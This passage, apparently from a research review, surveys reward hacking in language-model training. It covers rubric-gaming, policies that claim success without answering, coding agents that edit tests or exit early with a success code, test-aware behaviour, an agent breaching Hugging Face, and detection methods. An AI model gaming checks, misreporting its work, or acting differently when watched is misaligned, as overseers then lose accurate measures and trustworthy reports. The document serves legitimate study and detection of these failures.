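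Another of the study's results suggests why covering everything raises scores. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that the policy in the weak-grader run reached without the rubric. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but without the rubric it lacked information about which points would count. A policy without that information can raise its score by mentioning every point that might count.

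The judges' instructions probably strengthened their preference for the base policy. When judging without the rubric, they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer could lose points even if its error rate per claim was no higher. In a related analysis, responses that met more of the "contain this" criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements, but the result doesn't show that the policy became less accurate per claim.

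On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, likely because the policy's responses grew less there, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults. The rubrics can't explain this difference in ratings, though, because the judges saw no rubric and the policy was the same.

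Overall quality declined less with the stronger grader. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, the decline shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model. Each result comes from a single training run, and no human experts compared the final responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the rubrics caused the decline, because they did not train with improved ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with improved rubrics in *Rubric Armor*. They show how a response can say that the capital of France is Paris and that it is in Asia, and still earn full marks from a rubric that checks only the city's name. In their method, one model writes bad responses that satisfy the rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. The share of response pairs that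 the rubrics ranked correctly rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, and policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is good evidence that gaps in rubrics affect the trained model, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline in the medical run came from such gaps.

### Claiming credit without doing the work

Some policies learn to tell the grader that they have succeeded. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In one, the small model imitated complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. In the other, the small model wrote its own answers, and the larger model supplied its probabilities for each next token. Both versions then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

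After 600 steps, the model that had imitated complete answers often described an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, that each section was clearly labelled, that the response was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to a response from the other model that contained actual formulas.

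The researchers searched for such claims by matching keywords and phrases, which is simpler than training a classifier to flag reward hacking, as others have done. They flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses, telling it to ignore bare claims of success and to quote the text that earned each credit. The first model's average score across all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Because Qwen3-32B regraded only the flagged responses, the first model's flagged responses lost about 0.57 each on average.

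Only 1.7% of the second model's responses were up for regrading, so its average could hardly have changed. Its steady score therefore can't show whether the stricter instructions also penalise honest answers. In the study's overall comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every response to a set of held-out prompts, and the two methods scored much closer together, at 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The size of the collapse probably depends on the grader and the checkpoint, but the physics example leaves little doubt that the behaviour is real.

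The smaller model may have picked up the habit by imitating the larger one. If some of the larger model's answers included a sentence about how complete they were, the smaller model would have learned to write such sentences, and reinforcement learning would have made them more common once the grader rewarded them. When the researchers repeated the experiment without telling the larger model to maximise its score, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "Discuss the performance implications" and to provide a numerical example, and earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A policy trained on legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* also stopped answering the questions.

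### Passing tests without solving the problem

Unit tests cover only some inputs, and a coding agent may be able to change the computer they run on. If the visible tests check that a function returns 12 for an input of 3 and 20 for 4, a program that stores those two answers will pass, even though it fails on all other inputs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) identifies several other shortcuts in tasks drawn from real software projects. An agent can look up the original developers' fix in the project's history, or edit the tests or the program that runs them. Code obtained by looking up the fix may work perfectly, but training is supposed to reward finding and fixing bugs. In response, the researchers deleted from the project histories every change made after the date of the original fix.

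*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) focuses on two ways to interfere with the tests. One makes the program quit early with the code that signals success, before any test can fail. The other adds a configuration file that changes how the testing tool reports results. The researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming-contest problems and used an automatic rule to label hacks. They inspected 400 of the submissions labelled as hacks by hand, and all 400 were hacks, so the rule raises few false alarms. They did not check for hacks that the rule had missed.

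Leading models also take shortcuts, mostly when a task is hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) selected difficult tasks from a large pool and examined how coding agents from different companies approached them. On hard problems, the agents tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Such attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models made them as problems got harder. This pattern would be expected if honest work is the easiest way to earn the reward whenever it is likely to succeed. Some models recognised that they were in an isolated test environment and exploited it anyway.

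### How often do current models do this?

Developers publish some rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The clearest figures come from tasks that have no honest solution, where any apparent success must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives these rates with and without a prompt that discourages hacking:

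| Impossible task | Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every case. The prompt substantially reduced the newer model's hacking rates but did not reliably help with Opus 4.6. These rates are higher than users would see, because most real tasks can be done honestly.

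The rates reported for training and everyday use measure different things. In coding environments where the risk of hacking the grader was high, Digital Applied reports that about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes showed unstated awareness of being graded, and describes 6% as actively exploitative. For everyday use, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. That figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught, many of which may have had nothing to do with a score.

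OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

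A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a line to the prompt that identified it as part of a behaviour benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its code used, so convincingly that peralice first took the grader's cheating flags for false alarms. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

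### Which behaviours could a correlation have predicted?

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks into four levels, from surface features such as length up to tampering with the environment. A developer deciding what to measure can use a simpler division, based on what the policy exploits:

| What the policy exploits | Examples | Would a correlation before training have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
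| The grader's mistakes | Credit for half-met criteria, persuasive wrong answers, claims of success | Often, if the base policy's responses already trigger the mistakes |
| What the criteria omit | Long answers with more errors, programs that fit only the visible tests | Only if the gold grader looks beyond the criteria |
| The scoring machinery | Quitting before the tests run, editing the tests | Almost never |

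The weak rubric grader's errors were the most predictable. It agreed with the panel less often than the stronger grader did on the base policy's responses, and the policy exploited it more. Its kinds of mistake also stayed the same throughout training, so a sample taken beforehand would have revealed them. Claims of success were harder to predict. Both models in that experiment trained against the same grader, but only one learned to make such claims in large numbers, so the grader's accuracy alone could not have predicted which model would.

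Gaps in the criteria are easy to miss because a gold grader often works from the same rubric. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, but the policy trained with it lost to its base model when the judges didn't use the rubric. Pooling different prompts can also hide the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled their data, responses with higher rubric scores appeared to contain the same number of incorrect claims or fewer, because hard prompts led to both low scores and many errors. But among responses to the same prompt, higher rubric scores went with more incorrect claims.

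The correlation between reward and task quality is nearly useless for detecting tampering. If the base policy never edits tests, its responses include no examples of edited tests passing, and test results may track the quality of its code almost perfectly. An agent that cheats by copying the original fix also keeps the correlation high, because its code works. Before training starts, developers can find these opportunities to cheat more directly by checking which files the agent can read and change.

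## How can comparing scores reveal reward hacking?

During training, a developer can look for reward hacking by scoring the same responses in more than one way. The second score may come from a better grader, an answer key, or the original grader after a change to some feature of the response that should not affect the score. If the training reward keeps rising and the other score does not, the policy may be exploiting the reward. But a decline in the policy's ability, badly formatted answers, and errors by the second grader can also make the scores diverge.

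### A second grader during training

The simplest check is to have a better grader mark the policy's responses at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this while training Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the training reward. Every 20 steps, the policy answered test prompts whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and a gold grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The researchers did not train on the gold grader's scores because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

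They tracked the gold score, the gap between the proxy and gold scores, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the proxy credits but the gold grader rejects. They also recorded the reward on the training prompts.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. These declines were not visible in the training reward, which averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science between steps 400 and 600.

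Grading each criterion separately also shows that the disagreement came almost entirely from the proxy crediting criteria that the gold grader did not. At step 600 of the medical run, the proxy credited 87.7% of criteria and the gold grader 48.7%. The proxy alone credited 41.5% of criteria, and the gold grader alone credited 2.5%, which accounts for the difference of 39 points. In science, the gold grader alone credited only 0.1%.

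*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a narrower measure for models that handle images as well as text. It takes only the responses that the training reward scored above the same model's response before reinforcement learning, and calculates the share that a separate judge labels as hacks. A high share means the reward favoured the hacks. A second grader that applies the same incomplete rubric will still miss the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found by judging responses without a rubric.

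### Could a biased judge produce the same curves?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain why the gold score falls while the proxy score rises. Such a bias would only shift that judge's curve by a constant.

A judge's bias is rarely a constant shift, even if its error rates never change. Suppose a share $\theta$ of criteria are truly met, and the judge correctly accepts a share $q_1$ of those and correctly rejects a share $q_0$ of the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this case, in which the expected score is

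$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = (1 - q_0) + (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta$$

A judge with $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.5$ gives a score of 63.5% to a policy that meets 30% of criteria, and 77% to one that meets 60%. It overrates the first policy by 33.5 points and the second by 17. But its score still rises whenever true quality rises, as does the score of any judge with $q_0 + q_1$ above 1. If two such judges have fixed error rates, their scores cannot move in opposite directions.

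So the argument holds when the curves move in opposite directions, but a widening gap is weak evidence of hacking unless the proxy score is also rising. The gap between this lenient judge and a perfect one will widen if quality falls for any reason, including lost ability.

The argument fails if a judge's bias depends on style and training changes the style. In this invented example, the proxy adds 10 points to any response with bulleted lists, and the gold grader subtracts 10:

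| | Base policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50 | 53 |
| Responses with bulleted lists | 10% | 80% |
| Proxy score | 51 | 61 |
| Gold score | 49 | 45 |

The proxy score rises and the gold score falls, although the responses have improved. Both judges use the same rules as before, but those rules now apply to many more responses. The policy has exploited the proxy's higher scores for lists, but the apparent loss of quality comes entirely from the gold grader.

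Real judges have biases of this kind. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both model and human judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem for developers who use one judge across several releases of a product. Each release changes the outputs the judge assesses, so the judge's error can change too, and its agreement with people on the old outputs does not establish its accuracy on the new ones.

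Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves cannot rule this out, but they offer two further pieces of evidence. First, late in training, the policy's responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Second, in science, the ordinary policy did much worse than a policy trained by their improved method on criteria that required comparisons (41.9% against 55.9%), but only slightly worse on those that required examples (59.5% against 63.4%). A gold grader that penalized only the formatting would probably have marked both kinds down by similar amounts, so a real loss of substance is the more likely explanation, though the researchers collected no human ratings to confirm it. Every late science response also reached the length limit, so part of the fall in the gold score may come from answers being cut off.

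Adding a third judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made of repeated votes from the same model. A calculation that treated the votes as independent typically missed the jury's real accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. Allowing for correlated errors reduced that gap to less than one point.

### Does dropping criteria reduce the hacking?

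Yang and colleagues used their measures to test a remedy called rubric dropout. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns credit only some of the time. These are the 8-billion-parameter results, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Run | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim | Training reward |
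|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, half dropped | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout barely changed the highest gold score in medicine, 31.5% compared with 31.2%. Its main effect was to slow the decline afterwards.

The science result is fairly convincing, but the medical one could be chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. The two runs had gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with the full rubric. The 3.1-point difference between these identical set-ups is larger than the two-point gain in the table.

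The medical runs also show why the gap is a poor way to compare training methods: a method can raise both scores and still widen the gap between them. Dropping 40% of the criteria gave a slightly higher gold score than using the full rubric (28.5% against 28.2%) but also a larger gap (41.3 against 40.3 points).

### A run that rewarded sounding like a lawyer

*Better Call Reward* describes a run simple enough to follow in full. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no question from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer. It counted citations ($c$), legal terms ($l$) and words ($w$):

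$$r_{\text{proxy}} = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

The tilde means that each count is measured in standard deviations above or below the base policy's average, with limits at 3 and −3. On 320 new questions, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
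| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Missing answers account for the entire fall in accuracy. The model answered only 10.9% of questions, which would have cut its overall accuracy to 6.1% even if it had stayed 55.6% accurate on those it answered. Its accuracy on answered questions rose to 65.7%, but this is weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, because the figure rests on about 35 answers and has a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. More than half of those answers were to two of the 16 kinds of question. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one right answer out of five.

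The answers may have gone missing because responses reached the 256-token limit. In the training logs, average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Since the answer had to come last, a response could be cut off before reaching it.

Length had the smallest weight in the reward, and the extra 86 words added only about 0.4 of a point. But the base policy rarely used citations or legal terms, so many of the responses that GRPO compared probably differed mainly in length. GRPO also rescales the scores, which makes even small differences matter. In one example from the smaller set, the base policy replied only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained policy wrote 203 words about the contract clause but didn't answer the question or use any citations or legal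 terms.

Because responses were limited to 256 tokens, the policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have learned to write long responses that were cut off before the answer. *Better Call Reward* calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests the first explanation, and offers a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward. The proof shows that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward and that long responses score higher than very short ones, but not that a long response without an answer scores higher than an equally long one with an answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it.

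### What did the diagnostics detect?

The researchers also logged a true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their first diagnostic is a rolling Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards of recent responses:

$$\rho_t = \text{corr}\left(\{r_{\text{proxy}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\; \{r_{\text{true}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\right)$$

The window $W$ was 128 responses, or four training steps. The final correlation was −0.020. Chance alone can easily produce values between about −0.17 and 0.17 in a sample of that size, so there was no measurable relationship. The correlation stayed near zero for the whole run, so it never dropped enough to serve as a warning.

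The second diagnostic, the "regret gap", measures how much of the rise in proxy reward has no matching rise in true reward:

$$\text{RG}_t = \left[\bar{r}_{\text{proxy}}(t) - \bar{r}_{\text{proxy}}(0)\right] - \alpha\left[\bar{r}_{\text{true}}(t) - \bar{r}_{\text{true}}(0)\right]$$

The bars indicate smoothed averages. The constant $\alpha$ converts true reward into proxy units. The researchers estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards moved together during that period. The regret gap reached nearly 2 during training and ended at 1.097, so by then about 1.1 points of proxy reward had no matching gain in correctness.

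The assumption behind $\alpha$ looks wrong for this run. On the 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose, all within the first tenth of training.

The true reward also failed to reflect most of the damage. Before training, the model got 160 of the 320 questions right and 128 wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07 because giving no answer scores better than giving a wrong one. Since the true reward changed so little, the regret gap mostly repeats the rise in the proxy. Counting formatted answers would have shown the problem more clearly than either diagnostic.

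A third diagnostic scored how much a response looked like legal writing, using the same three features as the reward. The score depended almost entirely on length and ended at 0.98 out of 1, too close to the maximum to distinguish between responses. A diagnostic that uses the same features as the reward will usually rise with it.

The researchers built this proxy by hand and it never measured correctness, so the run cannot show how a plausible learned proxy fails. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, what happened in the run would count as reward hacking only if the proxy had correlated with correctness at the start. A reward model trained on lawyers' preferences would begin with some information about which answers were right.

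### Hacking with a known cause

In most experiments, nobody knows exactly which of the grader's weaknesses the policy has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a weakness on purpose. One judge graded each response against a rubric, giving what they call the clean reward. A second judge looked for a single feature, and the response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it had that feature:

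$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The feature was one of four: a particular word or phrase, a warm closing remark, praise for the response itself, or a fixed three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. They tested each feature with each dataset, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

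The researchers dated the start of hacking to the point when two measures had both passed their thresholds. The first was the average difference between proxy and clean reward, which equals half the share of responses that earned the bonus. The second was how often the feature appeared among responses with near-perfect proxy scores. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The start ranged from step 68 for warm closings in medical answers to step 478 for self-praise in the instruction task. The layout hack spread gradually, so its start varied from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

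An early measurement partly predicted these dates. Over the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds of finding the feature in good responses by the odds of finding it in poor ones. Features with ratios near 1 appeared first, while self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and appeared last. Across the six runs, the Spearman correlation between ratio and date works out to −0.83, with a wide approximate interval from −0.98 to −0.05. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature spreads sooner if it often accompanies good work, because training rewards the two together. However, the earliest hack began just after the first 60 steps, so it may already have been spreading when they measured it.

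The experiment also shows that a second evaluation can fail to reveal a hack. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained on the clean reward alone. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policy learned to satisfy.

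To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 randomly chosen training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonable agreement, but a single average can't show whether the judge became less accurate once the policy's style had changed. Separate averages for before and after hacking began would have shown this.

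The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could tell when the hacking began without seeing the clean reward. The agent had the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each run. It compared early and late responses, guessed which trick the policy had learned, and counted how often the trick appeared at different steps to narrow down when it began. With its best underlying model, the agent's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The gradual layout hack accounted for 82 of those steps, though that estimate was still within the range that the thresholds allowed. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged sampled steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

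The agent was better at estimating when a hack appeared than at explaining it. In the run that rewarded warm closings, it estimated step 75 instead of 68, but wrongly attributed the hack to padding with comments about the response. All six test runs contained hacking, and the researchers did not test the agent on the two runs without it, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The agent also analyzed finished runs, whereas a developer would want a warning early enough to stop the run.

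### Changing features that should not matter

Developers don't know a real judge's weaknesses in advance. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes searching for them by changing features of an output that should not affect its score, then checking whether the score changes. For the question about the colour of the sky, a tester might add headings to a correct explanation or repeat its main sentence in different words. A judge that assesses only the explanation should give each version the same score.

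*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* applies tests of this kind to judges that choose between two responses. Swapping the order of the responses changed 32.0% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. A measure of how much harmless padding swayed the verdict was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Stronger judges are less biased, but a policy could still learn to exploit the remaining bias during training.

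Some changed verdicts are not due to the feature, because a judge that is mostly guessing will often change its verdict anyway. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only cases that the judge originally got right. If a judge first picks the better response but switches to the worse one after someone adds padding, the padding is the likely reason.

These tests show that a grader has a weakness, but not that the policy has exploited it. To check for exploitation, a developer can apply the same change to responses from before and after training. Suppose the average proxy score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 during training. An editor then rewrites both sets of responses as plain paragraphs with the same content, and their average scores are now 0.48 and 0.53. The gain has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05, so three-quarters of it depended on formatting.

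Someone has to check that the rewriting preserves the answer's meaning, because the score should also fall if the editor drops a fact. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, in which case part of the lost gain was a real improvement. The test covers only the features that someone thought to change. A developer who tested headings and length would have missed a judge's tendency to score answers higher for using the word "empower", which one of Wang and colleagues' policies learned to exploit.

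### How can a developer rule out other causes?

Suppose the proxy reward has risen and the gold score has fallen. The cause may be hacking, lost ability, format failure, grader noise or several of these together. In the legal run, for instance, the answers went missing because the reward paid for length, so it was both a format failure and a result of the reward. These checks separate the possibilities, starting with the cheapest:

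1. Check that the fall is larger than the noise. The gold grader should score the saved responses several more times, and the best checkpoint should answer the prompts again. The highest of 30 evaluations is usually partly lucky, so its score will tend to drop on a second try. Comparing results question by question also helps. In the legal run, 141 questions went from right to wrong and four went the other way, whereas noise alone would have produced similar numbers of each. If possible, repeat the training too, because Deng and colleagues found that runs with identical settings began hacking at different times.

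2. Look for format failure. Count the responses that reach the length limit and those from which the software can't extract an answer. Then raise the limit or ask for the answer first, and grade again. If the gold score recovers, the model could still answer and the format was hiding it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) avoids this problem in a multiple-choice task where some prompts hint at an answer. On those prompts, the proxy rewards the hinted answer and the true reward requires the correct one, but both use the same software to read the response. An unreadable response scores zero on both, so format failure can't make one score rise while the other falls.

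3. Test for lost ability. Ask the trained policy for a short, direct answer, and let it try each question several times. If its accuracy returns to the earlier level, it still has the ability and was not using it. If accuracy stays low, train a copy briefly on correct answers. A recovery within a few steps would suggest that the ability was never fully lost, though it might also mean that the model had quickly relearned it.

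4. Find out whether the proxy is responsible. Train a second policy with the same settings and a better reward, even if the budget allows only a short run. If that policy declines as well, the training settings or the prompts are probably at fault. Wang and colleagues could attribute their policies' losses to the bonus because they had also trained a policy without it.

5. Identify what the policy is exploiting. Start with responses that gained the most proxy reward, and have the gold grader mark any credit it would refuse. Look for a feature that those responses share and that became more common during training. Then remove the feature and have the proxy score the responses again. If the scores drop but the answers are no less useful, the proxy was paying for that feature.

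6. Have people compare responses from before and after the gold score peaked, since the gold grader may have its own bias about style. They should see the responses in random order, without scores or training steps. Wang and colleagues used a similar procedure when five of them labelled 120 responses for the presence of a known trick. All five gave the same label in 85 cases, and nearly all the disagreements were over whether the trick was absent or weak, or weak or dominant. Judging overall quality is harder than spotting a known trick, so a developer should expect less agreement and plan for more readers.

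## How can a model's outputs and internal activity reveal reward hacking?

A detector can look for reward hacking in a single response by reading the transcript, examining the model's internal activations as it writes, or measuring how much of its reasoning the model needed to earn the reward. Developers have to judge responses individually if they want to keep hacked ones out of training or stop an agent partway through a task, because average scores can show that a policy has gone wrong but not which responses were hacked. The best detectors do this well on collections of known examples, but most of those examples come from models prompted to cheat, and the detectors do worse on long tasks with tools.

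### Language models as readers

The simplest detector is a language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability that it contains hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors without extra training. It put eleven public datasets into a common format and drew 5,021 test items from six of them. Each item is a task with one response, either a short answer or a long series of tool calls, and about half the items are hacks. The detector gave each item a probability from 0 to 100 and flagged it as a hack at 50 or above.

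The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{hacks}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{clean}}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of hacks and clean responses. Suppose two hacks score 90 and 40 and two clean responses score 60 and 10. The hack scores higher in three of the four pairs of one hack and one clean response, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a response, so developers also have to report the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean responses that the detector flags.

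| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets only) | 0.960 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% |

Several of these models are small, and one full evaluation cost less than five dollars, so a leading model might well do better. The AUROC figures pool all the datasets, so a detector can get credit for distinguishing an obvious hack in one dataset from an obviously clean response in another. Computing AUROC within each dataset and then averaging lowers Qwen's figure only slightly, to 0.943.

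### Why most flags can be wrong

Qwen's published accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it caught about 90% of the hacks. With hacks making up half of the test, about 96% of its flags were correct. Hacking is usually much rarer than it was in this test. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs in which Qwen3-8B solved programming problems under a neutral prompt.

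Suppose 1% of transcripts contain hacking, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Among 10,000 transcripts there are 100 hacks, and the detector flags 90. It also flags about 347 of the 9,900 clean transcripts. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.035} \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% with no loss in the share of hacks caught. GPT-5 Nano's error rates would make only about one flag in 40 right.

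A second reader can check the flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 hacks and about 12 clean transcripts would remain flagged, so 87% of the flags would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because language models often make the same mistakes.

The share of transcripts flagged is more informative than any one flag. If training raised the true rate of hacking from 1% to 20%, the detector would flag 20.8% of transcripts instead of 4.4%. A developer would notice that change even though most of the early flags were false. This works only if the detector's error rates stay constant while the policy's style changes. The same assumption causes trouble when developers use a second grader to track quality.

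### Long tasks and missing reasoning

Two of the six datasets, MALT (from METR) and TRACE, contain long runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns. TRACE has 517 coding runs and comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). The four strongest detectors that covered all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two datasets than on the other four. Qwen had the largest drop, from 96.1% to 80.2%.

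The published figures imply that Qwen caught about 94% of hacks in the simpler datasets, with a false-positive rate of 2%, but only about 70% in the tool-use datasets, with a false-positive rate near 10%. If 1% of tool-use runs contained hacking, only about one flag in 15 would be right. Developers most need to monitor tool-use runs, since an agent with tools can edit tests or read answer files.

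Tool use may not be the cause, because the two groups of datasets also differ in length, kinds of hack and labelling method, as Quan and colleagues point out. GPT-5 Nano was also more accurate on the tool-use runs. The kind of hack does make a difference, since Deshpande and colleagues found that leading models had much more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code.

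Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which can reveal a hack. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* shows an example from a frontier model that was supposed to fix a small code repository. But reasoning can also mislead a model that reads the transcript. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the AUROC of the small Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849. The stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash fell slightly, from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 items, and GPT-5 Nano stayed at 0.816. A plausible justification may mislead a weak model more easily, though the experiment did not test this explanation. All three models did far worse when they saw only the reasoning, with AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.655.

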